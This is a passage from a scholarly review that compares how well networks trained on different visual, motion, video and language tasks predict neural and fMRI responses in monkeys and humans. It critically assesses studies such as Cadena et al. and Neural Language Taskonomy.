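The fMRI studies can't show whether one task's features predict individual neurons' responses better than another's. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) tested this in two macaques in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*. They lowered a thin probe with 32 contacts into the cortex and isolated the electrical spikes of 458 single neurons in V1 and 255 in V4, a middle stage of the ventral stream.

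The monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while greyscale photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of objects. For each brain area, the researchers showed about 10,000 photographs once each to fit the models. They showed another 75 photographs between 40 and 55 times each to test the models. They excluded neurons for which the image accounted for less than 15% of the variance in spike counts, which left 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4.

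Cadena and colleagues then compared 23 Taskonomy networks and an untrained baseline. The two fMRI studies had taken features from the end of each encoder, but Cadena and colleagues tested five depths and kept the one that best predicted each area on separate validation images. They also fed each network the photographs at several resolutions. Units in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, and V4 neurons respond to larger parts than V1 neurons do, so a deep layer could match V4 merely because the sizes agree. Trying several resolutions reduces this risk.

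The readout, the part of the model that turns features into a predicted spike rate, was unusually restricted. A network layer produces a grid of positions with a list of features at each one. Ordinary regression can give a weight to every feature at every position, but this model learned a single grid location for each neuron and one weight for each feature at that location, then applied a simple function that keeps the predicted rate positive. This stops the readout from combining neighbouring positions, which matters because some neurons respond to a stripe of a given orientation anywhere within a small window. If a layer detected stripes only at exact positions, a readout that combined neighbouring positions could supply the missing tolerance, and the readout's computation would be wrongly attributed to the network.

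### Semantic tasks in V4

Each network's score was the correlation between a neuron's predicted response and its average response over repeats, averaged over neurons. In V4, the scene-classification network scored 0.412 and the object-classification network 0.409. Three networks trained on 3D tasks (3D keypoints, 2.5D segmentation and surface normals) came next, about 81% of the way from the untrained baseline to scene classification. The 2D edge and 2D keypoint networks did no better than the baseline. When Cadena and colleagues compared the task groups neuron by neuron, a substantial fraction of the neurons were predicted better by one group than the other, so the differences do not come from just a few unusual cells.

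This result contradicts the fMRI map by Dwivedi and colleagues, in which edge detection best predicted responses in hV4, the human counterpart of V4. Cadena and colleagues suggest that fMRI may average out the nonlinear properties of single cells, which would favour the simpler features in the late layers of 2D networks. The choice of layer probably matters too, since V4 neurons matched intermediate layers best. But the studies also differ in species, photographs and scoring method, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. The monkey result agrees better with Wang and colleagues' finding that the two classification networks predicted best everywhere.

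Semantic segmentation also depends on knowing what things are, but it scored only 0.374 in V4. Cadena and colleagues attribute this to the design of the Taskonomy network. Its decoder receives only the encoder's final output, so the encoder has to preserve the exact position of every object boundary, whereas V4 neurons tolerate small shifts. If this explanation is right, a low score can reflect how the network divides processing between encoder and decoder, even when every encoder has the same architecture.

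### What 2D and 3D tasks add in V4

The 3D networks scored only a little below the classification networks, and physiologists have found V4 neurons that respond to solid shape, texture and other non-semantic properties. A single semantic network might therefore miss part of what V4 does. To test this, Cadena and colleagues trained one readout on two networks at once. Because a joint model is harder to fit, they started from the readout weights already found for one network, set the weights for the other to zero, and continued training.

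The researchers tested all pairings of 12 networks, one of them untrained. Every pair predicted responses better than either of its members, with an average gain in V4 of 3.9% over the better one. The largest gain, 8.5%, came from adding the 2D segmentation network to the 3D keypoints network. To check whether the gains came just from having more features, they also paired each network with a copy of itself and with the untrained network. Pairing a network with a different trained network always worked better than either of these controls.

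Networks trained on 2D and 3D tasks explain part of the V4 response that a single semantic network misses, but adding a second semantic network helps about as much. Scene classification scored 0.433 when paired with 2D segmentation, 0.431 with 3D keypoints and 0.432 with object classification. These pairs could still have explained different parts of the response, so Cadena and colleagues added a third network to the two semantic ones. The average improvement was 0.4% and the largest 1.1%, within the variation between training runs. They concluded that V4's sensitivity to 2D and 3D properties can arise from purely semantic goals.

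The conclusion is reasonable, but they tested it in only one direction, with the two semantic networks as the base. They did not report whether object classification would add anything to scene classification plus 2D segmentation. If it adds nothing either, the second network's objective hardly matters. The better argument for semantic objectives is that every top pair they list for V4 contains a classification network.

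All of these models leave most of the variation in V4 responses unexplained. The best single Taskonomy network accounted for 12.5% of the explainable variance. Cadena and colleagues attribute this partly to their experimental design, which had no blanks between photographs, so V4 responses still carried traces of the previous image, which the models did not receive as input. They also attribute it to a difference in images, because the networks were trained on pictures of rooms and the monkeys saw ImageNet.

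### ImageNet networks in V4

The second explanation is testable, because many public networks have been trained on ImageNet. Cadena and colleagues tried seven of them, and all scored higher in V4 than the best Taskonomy network. The highest score, 0.479, came from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when an image is altered very slightly to fool it. This network led scene classification by 0.067, more than the 0.038 gap between scene classification and semantic segmentation.

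The ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 gives the cleanest comparison. It has nearly the same architecture as the Taskonomy encoders and, like one of them, was trained to classify objects, but it learned from different images and matched V4 better. Training images therefore affect the match to V4 about as much as the choice among many tasks does. Some of the ResNet-50's advantage surely arises because the photographs shown to the monkeys also came from ImageNet.

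Semantic labels were also unnecessary, since the self-supervised network SimCLR matched V4 as well as the ResNet-50 trained with labels did. Cadena and colleagues argue that SimCLR's training rewards the same tolerance to image changes that object recognition requires, and that its features predict object labels well. On this account, "semantic" describes what the features are useful for, and several training objectives can produce such features.

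They also acknowledge that their ranking of tasks depends on the assumption that the effect of the objective is the same whatever the training images. They had to assume this because no one has labelled ImageNet for all the Taskonomy tasks. A network that learned to estimate depth from ImageNet photographs might rank higher.

### Self-motion and the motion areas

The Taskonomy networks process photographs, while much of the dorsal stream responds to movement. Most modelling of these motion responses has focused on two areas, the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST). MT neurons respond to motion in a particular direction. MST receives signals from MT and responds to larger patterns, such as the outward flow of the whole scene when an animal walks forward. This motion across the eye is called optic flow.

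Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, proposed that such neurons help an animal keep track of its own movement. They trained a network, DorsalNet, to estimate a walking observer's direction of travel, speed and head rotation from about 40,000 short simulated clips of what the observer would see. Its filters spanned several video frames as well as positions in the image. DorsalNet accounted well for recordings from the dorsal stream of monkeys, while networks trained on clips of human actions, with or without labels, did not. Across networks and layers, lower error on the self-motion task was associated with a better match to the neurons (the correlation between error and match was −0.66 in MT and −0.53 in MST).

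This effect of the objective is larger than any in V4, but the comparison is less controlled than Taskonomy's because the training videos changed along with the task. In the same work, the researchers also applied one self-supervised method, which learns by predicting what comes next, to two sets of videos. After training on human actions, the network's first filters were selective for orientation but not for direction of motion. After training on the simulated walks, they were selective for both. Changing the videos alone can therefore produce direction selectivity, a basic property of motion neurons, without training the network to estimate self-motion.

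Others doubt that accuracy at estimating self-motion is what shapes MST. Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, trained networks to estimate movement from optic flow fields, which are grids of 15 × 15 arrows showing the motion at each point. They compared these networks with a model that has no such task. It starts from a table $A$ of the responses of 9,000 simulated MT neurons and looks for two smaller tables whose product approximates it,

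$$A \approx HW,$$

with no negative numbers allowed anywhere. $W$ holds the strengths of the connections from MT to 896 simulated MST neurons, and $H$ holds those neurons' responses. The model's only objective is to reconstruct its input from a limited set of parts.

When the simulated observer moved and turned at once, this model estimated the movement much less accurately than the ordinary networks did. Yet its neurons were more like real ones, such as those in the dorsal part of MST, where more neurons prefer sideways or vertical movement than if no axis were favored, and a neuron's preferred direction of travel usually lies at about 90° to its preferred axis of rotation. Layton and Steinmetz compared tuning statistics like these with published ones. They did not predict individual neurons' responses to video, so their result doesn't refute that of Mineault and colleagues, but it weakens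 the idea that a network will develop a brain-like area if it gets good enough at the task.

Other studies have also found good matches without self-motion labels. Layton (2026) reports that networks that compress and reconstruct motion signals resemble MST more closely than those that estimate self-motion. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes an unsupervised model that predicted neurons' responses much better than DorsalNet on the same recordings. Training input also matters. In *The influence of realistic optic flow and ecological self-motion statistics*, Lyon and Layton (2025) found a better match to MST after training on more realistic optic flow. These results suggest that a model of the motion areas needs to learn from the kind of motion a moving observer encounters, and that estimating self-motion is one of several suitable objectives.

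*STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of 2,244 neurons, mostly in MT and MST, from two macaques watching about 4,500 clips filmed from a first-person view. The largest earlier dorsal-stream dataset with naturalistic stimuli had 45 neurons. Networks whose filters were fitted directly to the neurons' responses predicted them better than the task-trained networks did, including the self-motion network, and better than a classic model built from moving-stripe filters. The self-motion network therefore misses some of the response that a model could predict from the video. This doesn't mean that another task would do better, because the fitted networks were trained on the neural responses themselves. In a network trained to recognise actions, the early layers predicted the neurons better than the later ones, so MT and MST seem to have more to do with basic features of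 motion than with naming actions.

### Brain responses to short clips

Researchers have compared how well image and video networks predict human fMRI responses to three-second clips. The scanner is too slow to follow the movement within a clip, but the responses still depend on it. Gamal, Ehab and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity*, cite evidence that predictions get worse when the frames are shuffled. They fitted regressions from more than 35 networks to the responses of ten people and found that video networks predicted visual cortex better than image networks did. But most of the video networks were trained to recognise actions, while the supervised image networks were trained to classify objects in still photographs, so the advantage could come from processing information over time or from the different task.

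Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025), in *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*, added a group of networks that helps to separate the two. Their 99 networks included 41 image networks trained to classify objects and 41 video networks trained to recognise actions. The added group consisted of 10 networks trained to recognise actions from the same videos as the video networks, but these process each frame separately and then pool the results. The researchers used RSA on 102 clips that each of ten people had watched ten times, and took the best layer of each network for each brain region.

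| Comparison | What changes | Early visual cortex | Later areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object networks and frame-by-frame action networks | Training labels and images | No gain from actions, perhaps a slight loss | Action networks generally match better |
| Frame-by-frame and video action networks | Whether the network relates frames to one another | Video networks match clearly better | Little difference |

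In the early areas, the gain came from relating frames to one another. In V2, the best video network came close to the noise ceiling for some participants. In later areas, such as those that respond to objects and faces, the gain came from learning action categories and appeared only in the networks' final classification layer. Sartzetaki and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Later areas may mainly represent what is happening, or they may represent finer details of events that current video networks fail to capture, so that only the action label matches.

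The comparison in the first row of the table, unlike the one in the second, changed the training images along with the labels. The object networks learned from ImageNet and the action networks from Kinetics, a collection of clips of people doing things. Another result from the same study suggests that the change of images could matter. Four networks trained on a different set of action videos, which never shows faces, matched the face-selective areas significantly less well than the same four designs trained on Kinetics. By contrast, extending Kinetics from 400 to 710 kinds of action made almost no difference. Still, a gain confined to the classification layer is easier to explain by the labels than by the images.

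In an earlier study, *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences*, Tacchetti, Isik and Poggio (2016) also linked action recognition to brain responses, but with a stricter task. They filmed five actors drinking, eating, jumping, running and walking, from several angles. They then built four video models, trained a classifier on each model's features to name the action, and tested it on an angle absent from its training. The models that coped better with the change of angle also better matched people's brain responses, recorded by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. When the angle stayed the same, classification accuracy did not separate all four models. However, the models differed in how they pooled and learned their features, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a training objective. It also doesn't locate the effect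 in a particular brain area.

The human data on motion areas are less decisive than the monkey recordings. Sartzetaki and colleagues found no sign that learning action categories improved the match more in MT or the scene-selective RSC than elsewhere, which fits the failure of action networks on monkey neurons. But they note that other work found the advantage of video networks mainly in MT and an area that responds to bodies, and they suggest that differences in the scans, feature compression or alignment measure could explain the disagreement. They tested no self-motion network, so their results can't show whether human MT shares the preference that Mineault and colleagues found in monkeys.

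### Why the task matters little in V1

V1 differs from all of these areas. In the recordings by Cadena and colleagues, the top Taskonomy networks for V1 came from three different groups and had almost the same scores, with semantic segmentation at 0.6900, depth estimation at 0.6898 and 2D segmentation at 0.6886. The best of them accounted for about half of the explainable variance, four times as much as in V4.

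To measure how much the training task matters in each area, Cadena and colleagues divided each network's gain over the untrained baseline by the average gain, then computed the variance across the 23 networks. For example, gains of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 become 0.91, 1 and 1.09, with a variance of about 0.008, while gains of 0, 0.05 and 0.10 become 0, 1 and 2, with a variance of 1. The variance was significantly higher in V4 than in V1. Dividing by the average exaggerates the spread in an area where training helps less overall, but a simpler comparison also shows that the task matters more in V4. In V1, the typical network of every task group achieved at least 74% of the best group's gain over the untrained baseline. In V4, the typical 2D network achieved 16%.

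Training does matter in V1, since every trained group beat the untrained baseline. The task probably matters so little because V1 matched an early layer best in every network, and early layers have to support whatever comes later. This agrees with what Dwivedi and Roig found in humans. Networks with equal scores can still have different features. The 2D keypoint network was not among the top ten for V1 on its own, but it was in most of the best pairs, so it evidently supplies something the others lack. The best pair combined it with the scene classification network and scored 0.711.

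The motion studies show a similar pattern. Across the networks that Mineault and colleagues compared, error on the self-motion task correlated less strongly with the match to V1 (−0.39) than with the match to MT or MST. In the human video data, networks that relate frames to one another predicted early visual cortex better, but changing the labels did not improve prediction. The best-predicting task is therefore informative about V4, and probably about MT and MST if the training videos are suitable. In V1 it is close to arbitrary. Semantic segmentation predicted V1 best by only 0.0002, which is no reason to think that V1 labels objects.

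## Language tasks compared on reading and listening

*Neural Language Taskonomy* (Oota, Arora and colleagues, 2022) also applied the Taskonomy approach to language, comparing how well networks trained on ten language tasks predicted fMRI responses while people read sentences or listened to a story. The tasks that gave the best predictions differed between reading and listening, and Oota and colleagues concluded that people process language more deeply when they listen. But their comparison has weaker controls than the comparisons of vision tasks, and later work raises doubts about whether some of these recordings can be used to rank language tasks at all.

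Oota and colleagues downloaded ten networks that other people had fine-tuned from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a narrower task. The last column of the table gives the main result.

| Task | What the network learns to do | Among the best for |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | Find the expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the piranha" and "it" | Reading |
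| Named entity recognition | Pick out the names of people, places and companies | Reading |
| Semantic role labelling | Mark who did what to whom | Reading |
| Shallow syntax parsing | Divide a sentence into phrases | Reading |
| Paraphrase detection | Judge whether two sentences mean the same | Listening |
| Summarisation | Reduce a text to its main points | Listening |
| Natural language inference | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Listening |
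| Question answering | Find the answer to a question in a passage | Neither |
| Sentiment analysis | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | Neither |
| Word sense disambiguation | Decide which meaning of a word applies, such as the animal or the computer "mouse" | Neither |

### The Pereira and Narratives recordings

The reading data come from the Pereira dataset, in which five people read 627 simple encyclopedic sentences on topics such as piranhas and how mountains form. The sentences came from 168 passages of three or four sentences each. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. The dataset contains one response per voxel for each sentence.

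For listening, Oota and colleagues used Narratives, a collection of fMRI recordings from 345 people who heard spoken stories. They analysed data from the 82 people who heard the story "Pie Man". The scanner recorded the whole brain every 1.5 seconds, which gave 259 scans per person, or about six and a half minutes of data.

They passed the text of the sentences or the story through each network and took the features of its last layer, 768 numbers for each word. For reading, they gave the network one sentence at a time and averaged the features over the words in that sentence. For listening, they gave it ten sentences at a time and averaged over the words spoken during each scan. They don't mention correcting for the delay in the blood response. They fitted a ridge regression for each network and person on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every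 tenth had served as test data.

### The 2V2 accuracy score

One of their measures, 2V2 accuracy, tests whether the predictions are specific enough to tell two sentences apart. Take the measured brain patterns $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ for two sentences, and the patterns $\hat{Y}_i$ and $\hat{Y}_j$ that the regression predicts for them. The pair counts as correct if

$$d(Y_i,\hat{Y}_i) + d(Y_j,\hat{Y}_j) < d(Y_i,\hat{Y}_j) + d(Y_j,\hat{Y}_i),$$

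where $d$ is the cosine distance, which is small when two patterns have a similar shape, whatever their overall strength. The score is the share of all pairs that are correct, and guessing gives 50%.

Suppose one sentence is about piranhas and the other about mountains. The measured piranha pattern is 0.3 from the piranha prediction and 0.6 from the mountain prediction. The measured mountain pattern is 0.5 from the mountain prediction and 0.4 from the piranha prediction. The distances add up to 0.8 for the correct matching and 1.0 for the swapped matching, so the pair counts as correct, even though the mountain pattern is closer to the piranha prediction.

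The score doesn't show what makes the sentences distinguishable. The 627 sentences form 196,251 pairs, and only 873 pairs contain two sentences from the same passage. A network whose features identified only each sentence's passage could therefore get more than 99% of the pairs right.

Oota and colleagues' correlation measure also differs from the usual linear predictivity. Wang and colleagues correlated predicted and measured responses across pictures, one voxel at a time. Oota and colleagues correlated them across all the voxels of a region, one sentence at a time, and averaged the results. Some voxels may respond more strongly than others to every sentence. If the researchers don't first subtract each voxel's average, a model that predicts the same typical pattern for every sentence will score well. This may partly explain why Oota and colleagues' correlations for reading reached about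 0.7, far above the values in the visual studies.

### Different tasks for reading and for listening

Coreference resolution, named entity recognition, semantic role labelling and shallow syntax parsing predicted the reading responses best. Paraphrase detection, summarisation and natural language inference predicted the listening responses best. In both datasets, plain BERT did worse than at least five of the ten fine-tuned networks in every region, so fine-tuning improved the match for some tasks. For up to half of the ten tasks, it may have had no effect or made the match worse.

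The regional results are mostly what one would expect. For reading, the networks predicted responses better in the language regions of the left hemisphere than in those of the right. For listening, correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.229. They were low in the early auditory cortex, which processes sound, and the networks received only the story's words, not its sound. Correlations were highest in the posterior medial cortex, a region near the midline that Oota and colleagues associate with higher language functions.

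Oota and colleagues repeated the listening analysis with 16 people who heard a second story and 18 who heard a third, and the same three tasks did best.

Their significance tests support the rankings less well. They state that the four best tasks for reading did significantly better than the others. But in the pairwise tests they list for the two language regions and four visual regions, every significant difference involves coreference resolution, so none shows that named entities, semantic roles or shallow syntax did better than, say, sentiment analysis. In the right-hemisphere language region, coreference resolution also differed significantly from semantic roles and shallow syntax, which they also count among the four best.

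For listening, summarisation may have ranked only in the middle of the tasks in the posterior medial cortex. In pairwise tests there, it differed significantly from both paraphrase detection and natural language inference. It also differed less clearly than question answering did from shallow syntax, one of the weakest tasks in that region.

The tests also treat people as the sample, although the claim is about tasks. With 82 listeners, even a small difference between two networks can be statistically significant, but each task had only one network. A reviewer noted that fine-tuning results can vary with the random start and asked whether the findings held across several starts. Oota and colleagues replied that they had used standard downloaded networks, so they can't show whether a second coreference network would also have done well.

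### Does listening engage deeper processing?

Oota and colleagues explain the two rankings by citing evidence that people are more mentally involved when listening than when reading. On this view, shallow tasks such as named entity recognition and shallow syntax are enough to predict brain responses during reading, while predicting responses during listening requires more complex tasks such as summarisation.

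Their own classification of the tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. They count only named entities and shallow syntax as syntactic, and treat semantic tasks as more complex. But coreference resolution and semantic role labelling, which they count as semantic, were also among the best tasks for reading. Coreference resolution, which had the clearest lead, is not a shallow task, because it requires a network to keep track of who or what a text is about.

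The two datasets also differ in much more than whether people read or listened:

| | Reading | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Encyclopedic sentences on many topics | One spoken story |
| People | 5 | 82 |
| Responses per person | 627, at least 8 seconds apart | 259, 1.5 seconds apart |
| Brain regions | Language, visual, default mode and attention networks | Auditory, posterior medial, temporal-parietal and frontal regions |
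| Text given to the network | One sentence at a time | Ten sentences at a time |

Any of these differences could change which network predicts best. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the text, the experimental conditions and the number of voxels might matter, although they believe that the networks' features are the main reason. A better test would have the same people read and hear the same text. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) used recordings of six people who did this with stories from a radio programme. If the ten networks ranked differently on the reading and listening recordings, the difference could not come from the text or the people.

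The networks are not well matched either. The Taskonomy networks all learned from the same images, but these ten learned their tasks from various text datasets. Natural language inference has one of the largest. One of its standard datasets has 393,000 training examples, compared with about 67,000 for a common sentiment dataset. The two syntactic networks learned from the same dataset, which could explain their similar results. The summarisation network is a version of BART, a different language model from BERT. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal datasets could have biased their results.

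The kind of answer each task requires may explain the rankings better than depth does. The four best tasks for reading all require the network to label particular words or phrases, whereas paraphrase detection and natural language inference require a single judgement about whole sentences. A network trained for such judgements may carry much the same information about the sentence at every word, so its features would change slowly over a story. The blood response also changes slowly, which would favour these networks in data with a scan every 1.5 seconds. A network that labels each word may keep the words more distinct, which could help when the researcher averages over a whole sentence. This account does not require reading and listening to differ in depth, but it has not been tested, and it does not fit word sense disambiguation, which labels words but did not lead for reading.

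### One layer and one ridge penalty

Oota and colleagues also used the same ridge penalty, $\lambda = 1$, for every network and voxel, while most studies choose it by cross-validation. A fixed penalty makes the comparison unfair because its effect depends on the scale of each network's features. If one network's features are ten times larger than another's, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are a hundred times larger, and the same penalty has a hundred times less effect.

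The penalty matters a great deal here because the regression had 768 features but only about 564 training sentences for reading and about 233 training scans for listening. In the language regions of one reader, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for coreference resolution, 0.81 for paraphrase detection and 1.9 for natural language inference. These networks are all versions of BERT, so the threefold difference in error may well mean that the penalty was too weak for the inference network's features. In that case, the error would be a poor guide to whether the brain uses the same information as the network.

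The last layer may also be a poor choice. Cadena and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of vision networks matched V4 best, and language models show a similar pattern on the Pereira data, as described below. The last layer, like the late encoder layers that Dwivedi and colleagues used, probably exaggerates the differences between tasks.

*Fine-tuned vs. Prompt-tuned Supervised Representations* (2023) questions whether fine-tuning is a good way to obtain task-trained features for studying the brain, because people don't learn new tasks this way. It compares fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns only a short addition to the input.

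### Tasks based on the sound of speech

A year after the language study, Oota, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Speech Taskonomy* to networks that take sound as input. They used networks fine-tuned for speech tasks to predict brain responses to spoken stories. Some of these tasks concern the sounds themselves, such as phoneme recognition, which identifies the individual speech sounds in an utterance. Others concern words, such as speech recognition and keyword spotting, or meaning, such as working out what a speaker wants. These tasks suit a listening experiment better than tasks based on a transcript, because they can also cover what happens in the auditory cortex. But they can't be used to compare listening with reading, since reading involves no sound.

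### Training on scrambled text

Three years before *Neural Language Taskonomy*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) compared language tasks with better controls in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*. They fine-tuned BERT themselves on four standard tasks: paraphrase detection, question answering, natural language inference and sentiment analysis. They used the same settings and 250 training steps for every task, and repeated the training eight times per task. Their brain data came from eight people who read 384 of the Pereira sentences.

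They trained a decoder, which, unlike an encoding model, predicts the network's features for a sentence from the brain's response to it. They compressed each response from about 200,000 voxels to 256 numbers, fitted a regularised linear regression from those numbers to the network's features, and measured the squared error. They also ranked all 384 sentences by how close their features were to the prediction, and recorded the correct sentence's rank.

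Fine-tuning BERT on the standard tasks made decoding worse on average. The increase in error was significant for every task except paraphrase detection.

Gauthier and Levy then designed tasks to remove particular kinds of information from the network. In one, the network filled in missing words as BERT does, but they shuffled the words within each paragraph, so it could rely only on which words appeared together. This training improved decoding on both measures, beyond plain BERT and beyond GloVe, which gives each word the same features in every context. Continuing BERT's ordinary training gave ambiguous results, as did training the network to predict only the missing word's part of speech.

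To find out what the scrambled training had changed, the researchers tested how well a sentence's grammatical structure could be recovered from each network's features. Recovery became harder as the scrambled training went on, although the features still contained more grammatical information than GloVe. Losing some of this information was associated with a better match to the brain.

Gauthier and Levy suggested that the brain may process grammar in ways that fMRI is too slow to detect or a linear decoder can't read. They also noted that participants only had to read each sentence and think about its meaning, so they may have read superficially. Decoding results are also hard to compare across networks because the decoder has to predict different features for each one. A network can become easier to decode because its features have become simpler, even if they are no closer to the brain's.

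Reviewers asked Oota and colleagues why their findings seemed so different. They answered that encoding and decoding results are not directly comparable, and suggested that scrambled text might do worse in an encoding study, especially one of listening. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) later reported a similar effect. Scrambling made language models worse at predicting fMRI recordings, though they still predicted some of the response.

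However, the reading results mostly agree for the tasks that both studies tested. The tasks that made decoding worse for Gauthier and Levy were natural language inference, question answering and sentiment analysis, and these also had higher errors than other tasks in Oota and colleagues' reading data. The studies look contradictory mainly because Gauthier and Levy didn't test coreference resolution or the other tasks that later did best.

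### Neighbouring sentences in training and test data

The brain data may also have been too easy to predict. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as how alert the person is. If a researcher assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random, the first and third sentences of a passage may be in the training set and the second in the test set. A model whose features are similar for sentences in the same passage can then predict the response to the second sentence from the responses to its neighbours. Contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in one set, prevent this.

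Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much shuffling matters. They built features that contain no information about language. No two passages share features, and neighbouring sentences within a passage have similar ones. With shuffled splits, these features predicted the Pereira responses better than GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the two Pereira experiments and 62.7% in the other. With contiguous splits, these features predict nothing, because a new passage shares no features with the training passages.

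Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best predicted the Pereira responses. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers did best and the middle layers worst. With contiguous splits the pattern reversed, and layer scores under the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Shuffled splits can therefore produce a wrong ranking as well as wrong scores.

Feghhi and colleagues list *Neural Language Taskonomy* among the studies that used shuffled splits, as does the larger study that followed, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Oota and colleagues say only that they used ten-fold cross-validation, and Hadidi and colleagues note that most of the eight studies on their list don't explain how they divided the data.

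If Oota and colleagues did shuffle the sentences, their reading ranking partly measures how well each network's features identify a passage. This could help explain why coreference resolution and named entity recognition did well, though no one has tested this explanation. Each Pereira passage concerns a single subject, and a network trained to keep track of people and things may give similar features to sentences about the same subject.

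The same problem might affect Gauthier and Levy's results, because they used eight-fold cross-validation and don't state whether they kept passages together. Their most successful training task taught the network which words appear in the same paragraph. That should make the features of sentences on the same subject more alike, which helps prediction when neighbouring sentences are divided between the training and test sets.

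### Sentence length, position and single words

Even with contiguous splits, simple features may explain some of the apparent alignment. Feghhi and colleagues used these splits to measure how much. They started with the number of words in each sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, then added GloVe-like features for individual words, and finally added features that depend on context.

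The first test used GPT2-XL with random weights, which predicts brain responses surprisingly well. Some researchers had taken this as evidence that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Length and position together accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the random network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. Adding the network to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel.

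Trained networks predicted brain responses better, but the simple features still accounted for most of the variance these networks explained. The table shows the share of each network's explained variance that the simple features also explain in the two Pereira experiments. RoBERTa-Large is closely related to BERT.

| Simple features | GPT2-XL | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39% and 61% | 38% and 64% |
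| Length, position and single words | 81% and 90% | 81% and 87% |
| The same, with word senses and sentence structure | 90% and 98% | 90% and 93% |

If single words, length and position account for more than 80% of what a network like BERT predicts about brain responses, the differences between its fine-tuned versions may mostly reflect how much information about the words each version keeps. Fine-tuning for sentiment analysis could discard some of that information, while fine-tuning to recognize named entities would have to keep some of it.

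The results for position apply only in part to *Neural Language Taskonomy*, in which Oota and colleagues gave their networks each sentence alone. Feghhi and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the earlier sentences of the passage as well, so its features could reflect the sentence's position. Sentence length could still have affected the features in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, because BERT encodes each word's position, and the average of these encodings depends on the number of words.

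Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to about 45 language models and three ways of combining features across words. In the Pereira data, position and word count accounted for about 55% of the variance explained by GloVe and more than 80% of the variance explained by a set of sentence-structure features. They concluded that this dataset is unsuitable for determining which features of language account for a model's success, and named *Neural Language Taskonomy* as one of the studies that had tried.

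They also tested whether the language models that predict one dataset well predict another well. With contiguous splits, and leaving out models like GloVe, the models' scores correlated significantly between datasets in only one of nine comparisons. That comparison was between the Pereira data and a set of brain recordings of people listening to stories, with features averaged over words as Oota and colleagues did. With shuffled splits, the correlations were significant in every comparison. If models often rank differently on different datasets, a change in task ranking between one reading dataset and one listening dataset is weak evidence that the brain treats reading and listening differently.

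Story recordings can contain position effects too. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a gradual change in the fMRI signal over the first 100 seconds of a story, regardless of the story's content, and they saw similar effects in their own listening data. In "Pie Man", 100 seconds is about a quarter of the recording. Oota and colleagues did not report removing those first 100 seconds.

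### A reply, and what remains untested

In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) reviewed the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues and agreed that shuffled splits had undermined several earlier results, but worried that readers would apply the criticism to the whole field. Nastase spot-checked other studies and found many that had used contiguous splits or separate test stories, and noted that researchers have routinely controlled for features such as word rate since at least 2016.

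Nastase also argued that the datasets were part of the problem. They are small, and their texts are mostly short and artificial, which could leave a language model little to do beyond representing words and position. Some results that fail on these data hold in larger recordings of people listening to natural stories. The choice of voxels may also matter, because Hadidi and colleagues analysed only those that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These voxels may be uniformly active whenever someone reads a sentence, which would favour simple features over those that distinguish meanings.

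Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published version. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed, and report that only one of 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets used shuffled splits. They also acknowledge that position and word count may have an advantage in the voxels they chose.

This defence applies less well to *Neural Language Taskonomy* than to other studies. Its reading data are the Pereira sentences, one of the disputed datasets, and the study did not control for word rate or position. Its listening data are natural stories of the kind Nastase recommends, but each story is short, and the study's features and regression have the weaknesses described above.

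Neither Feghhi and colleagues nor Hadidi and colleagues retested the ten task networks. They analysed general language models, so their results show that the Pereira data can produce misleading rankings, but not which task would come first with better methods. The existing checks on the ten-task rankings are partial:

- **Listening:** the same three tasks did best for two further stories, but Oota and colleagues used the same networks and the same analysis.
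- **Reading:** Gauthier and Levy's earlier decoding results agree that natural language inference, question answering and sentiment analysis match the data poorly, though they used some of the same sentences.
- **Coreference resolution, named entities, semantic roles and shallow syntax:** neither of these checks covers their lead in reading.

Better recordings might not be enough to separate the tasks. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) studied people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted responses in all three languages, and the results held across layers and architectures. The paper concludes that this alignment is weaker evidence of shared computations than researchers had assumed, and that it may mainly reflect word meanings. Networks fine-tuned from the same language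 model start with the same representations of word meanings, so any effect of their tasks would have to show up in the small part of the response that those representations don't explain.

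## Next-word prediction, summarising and following instructions

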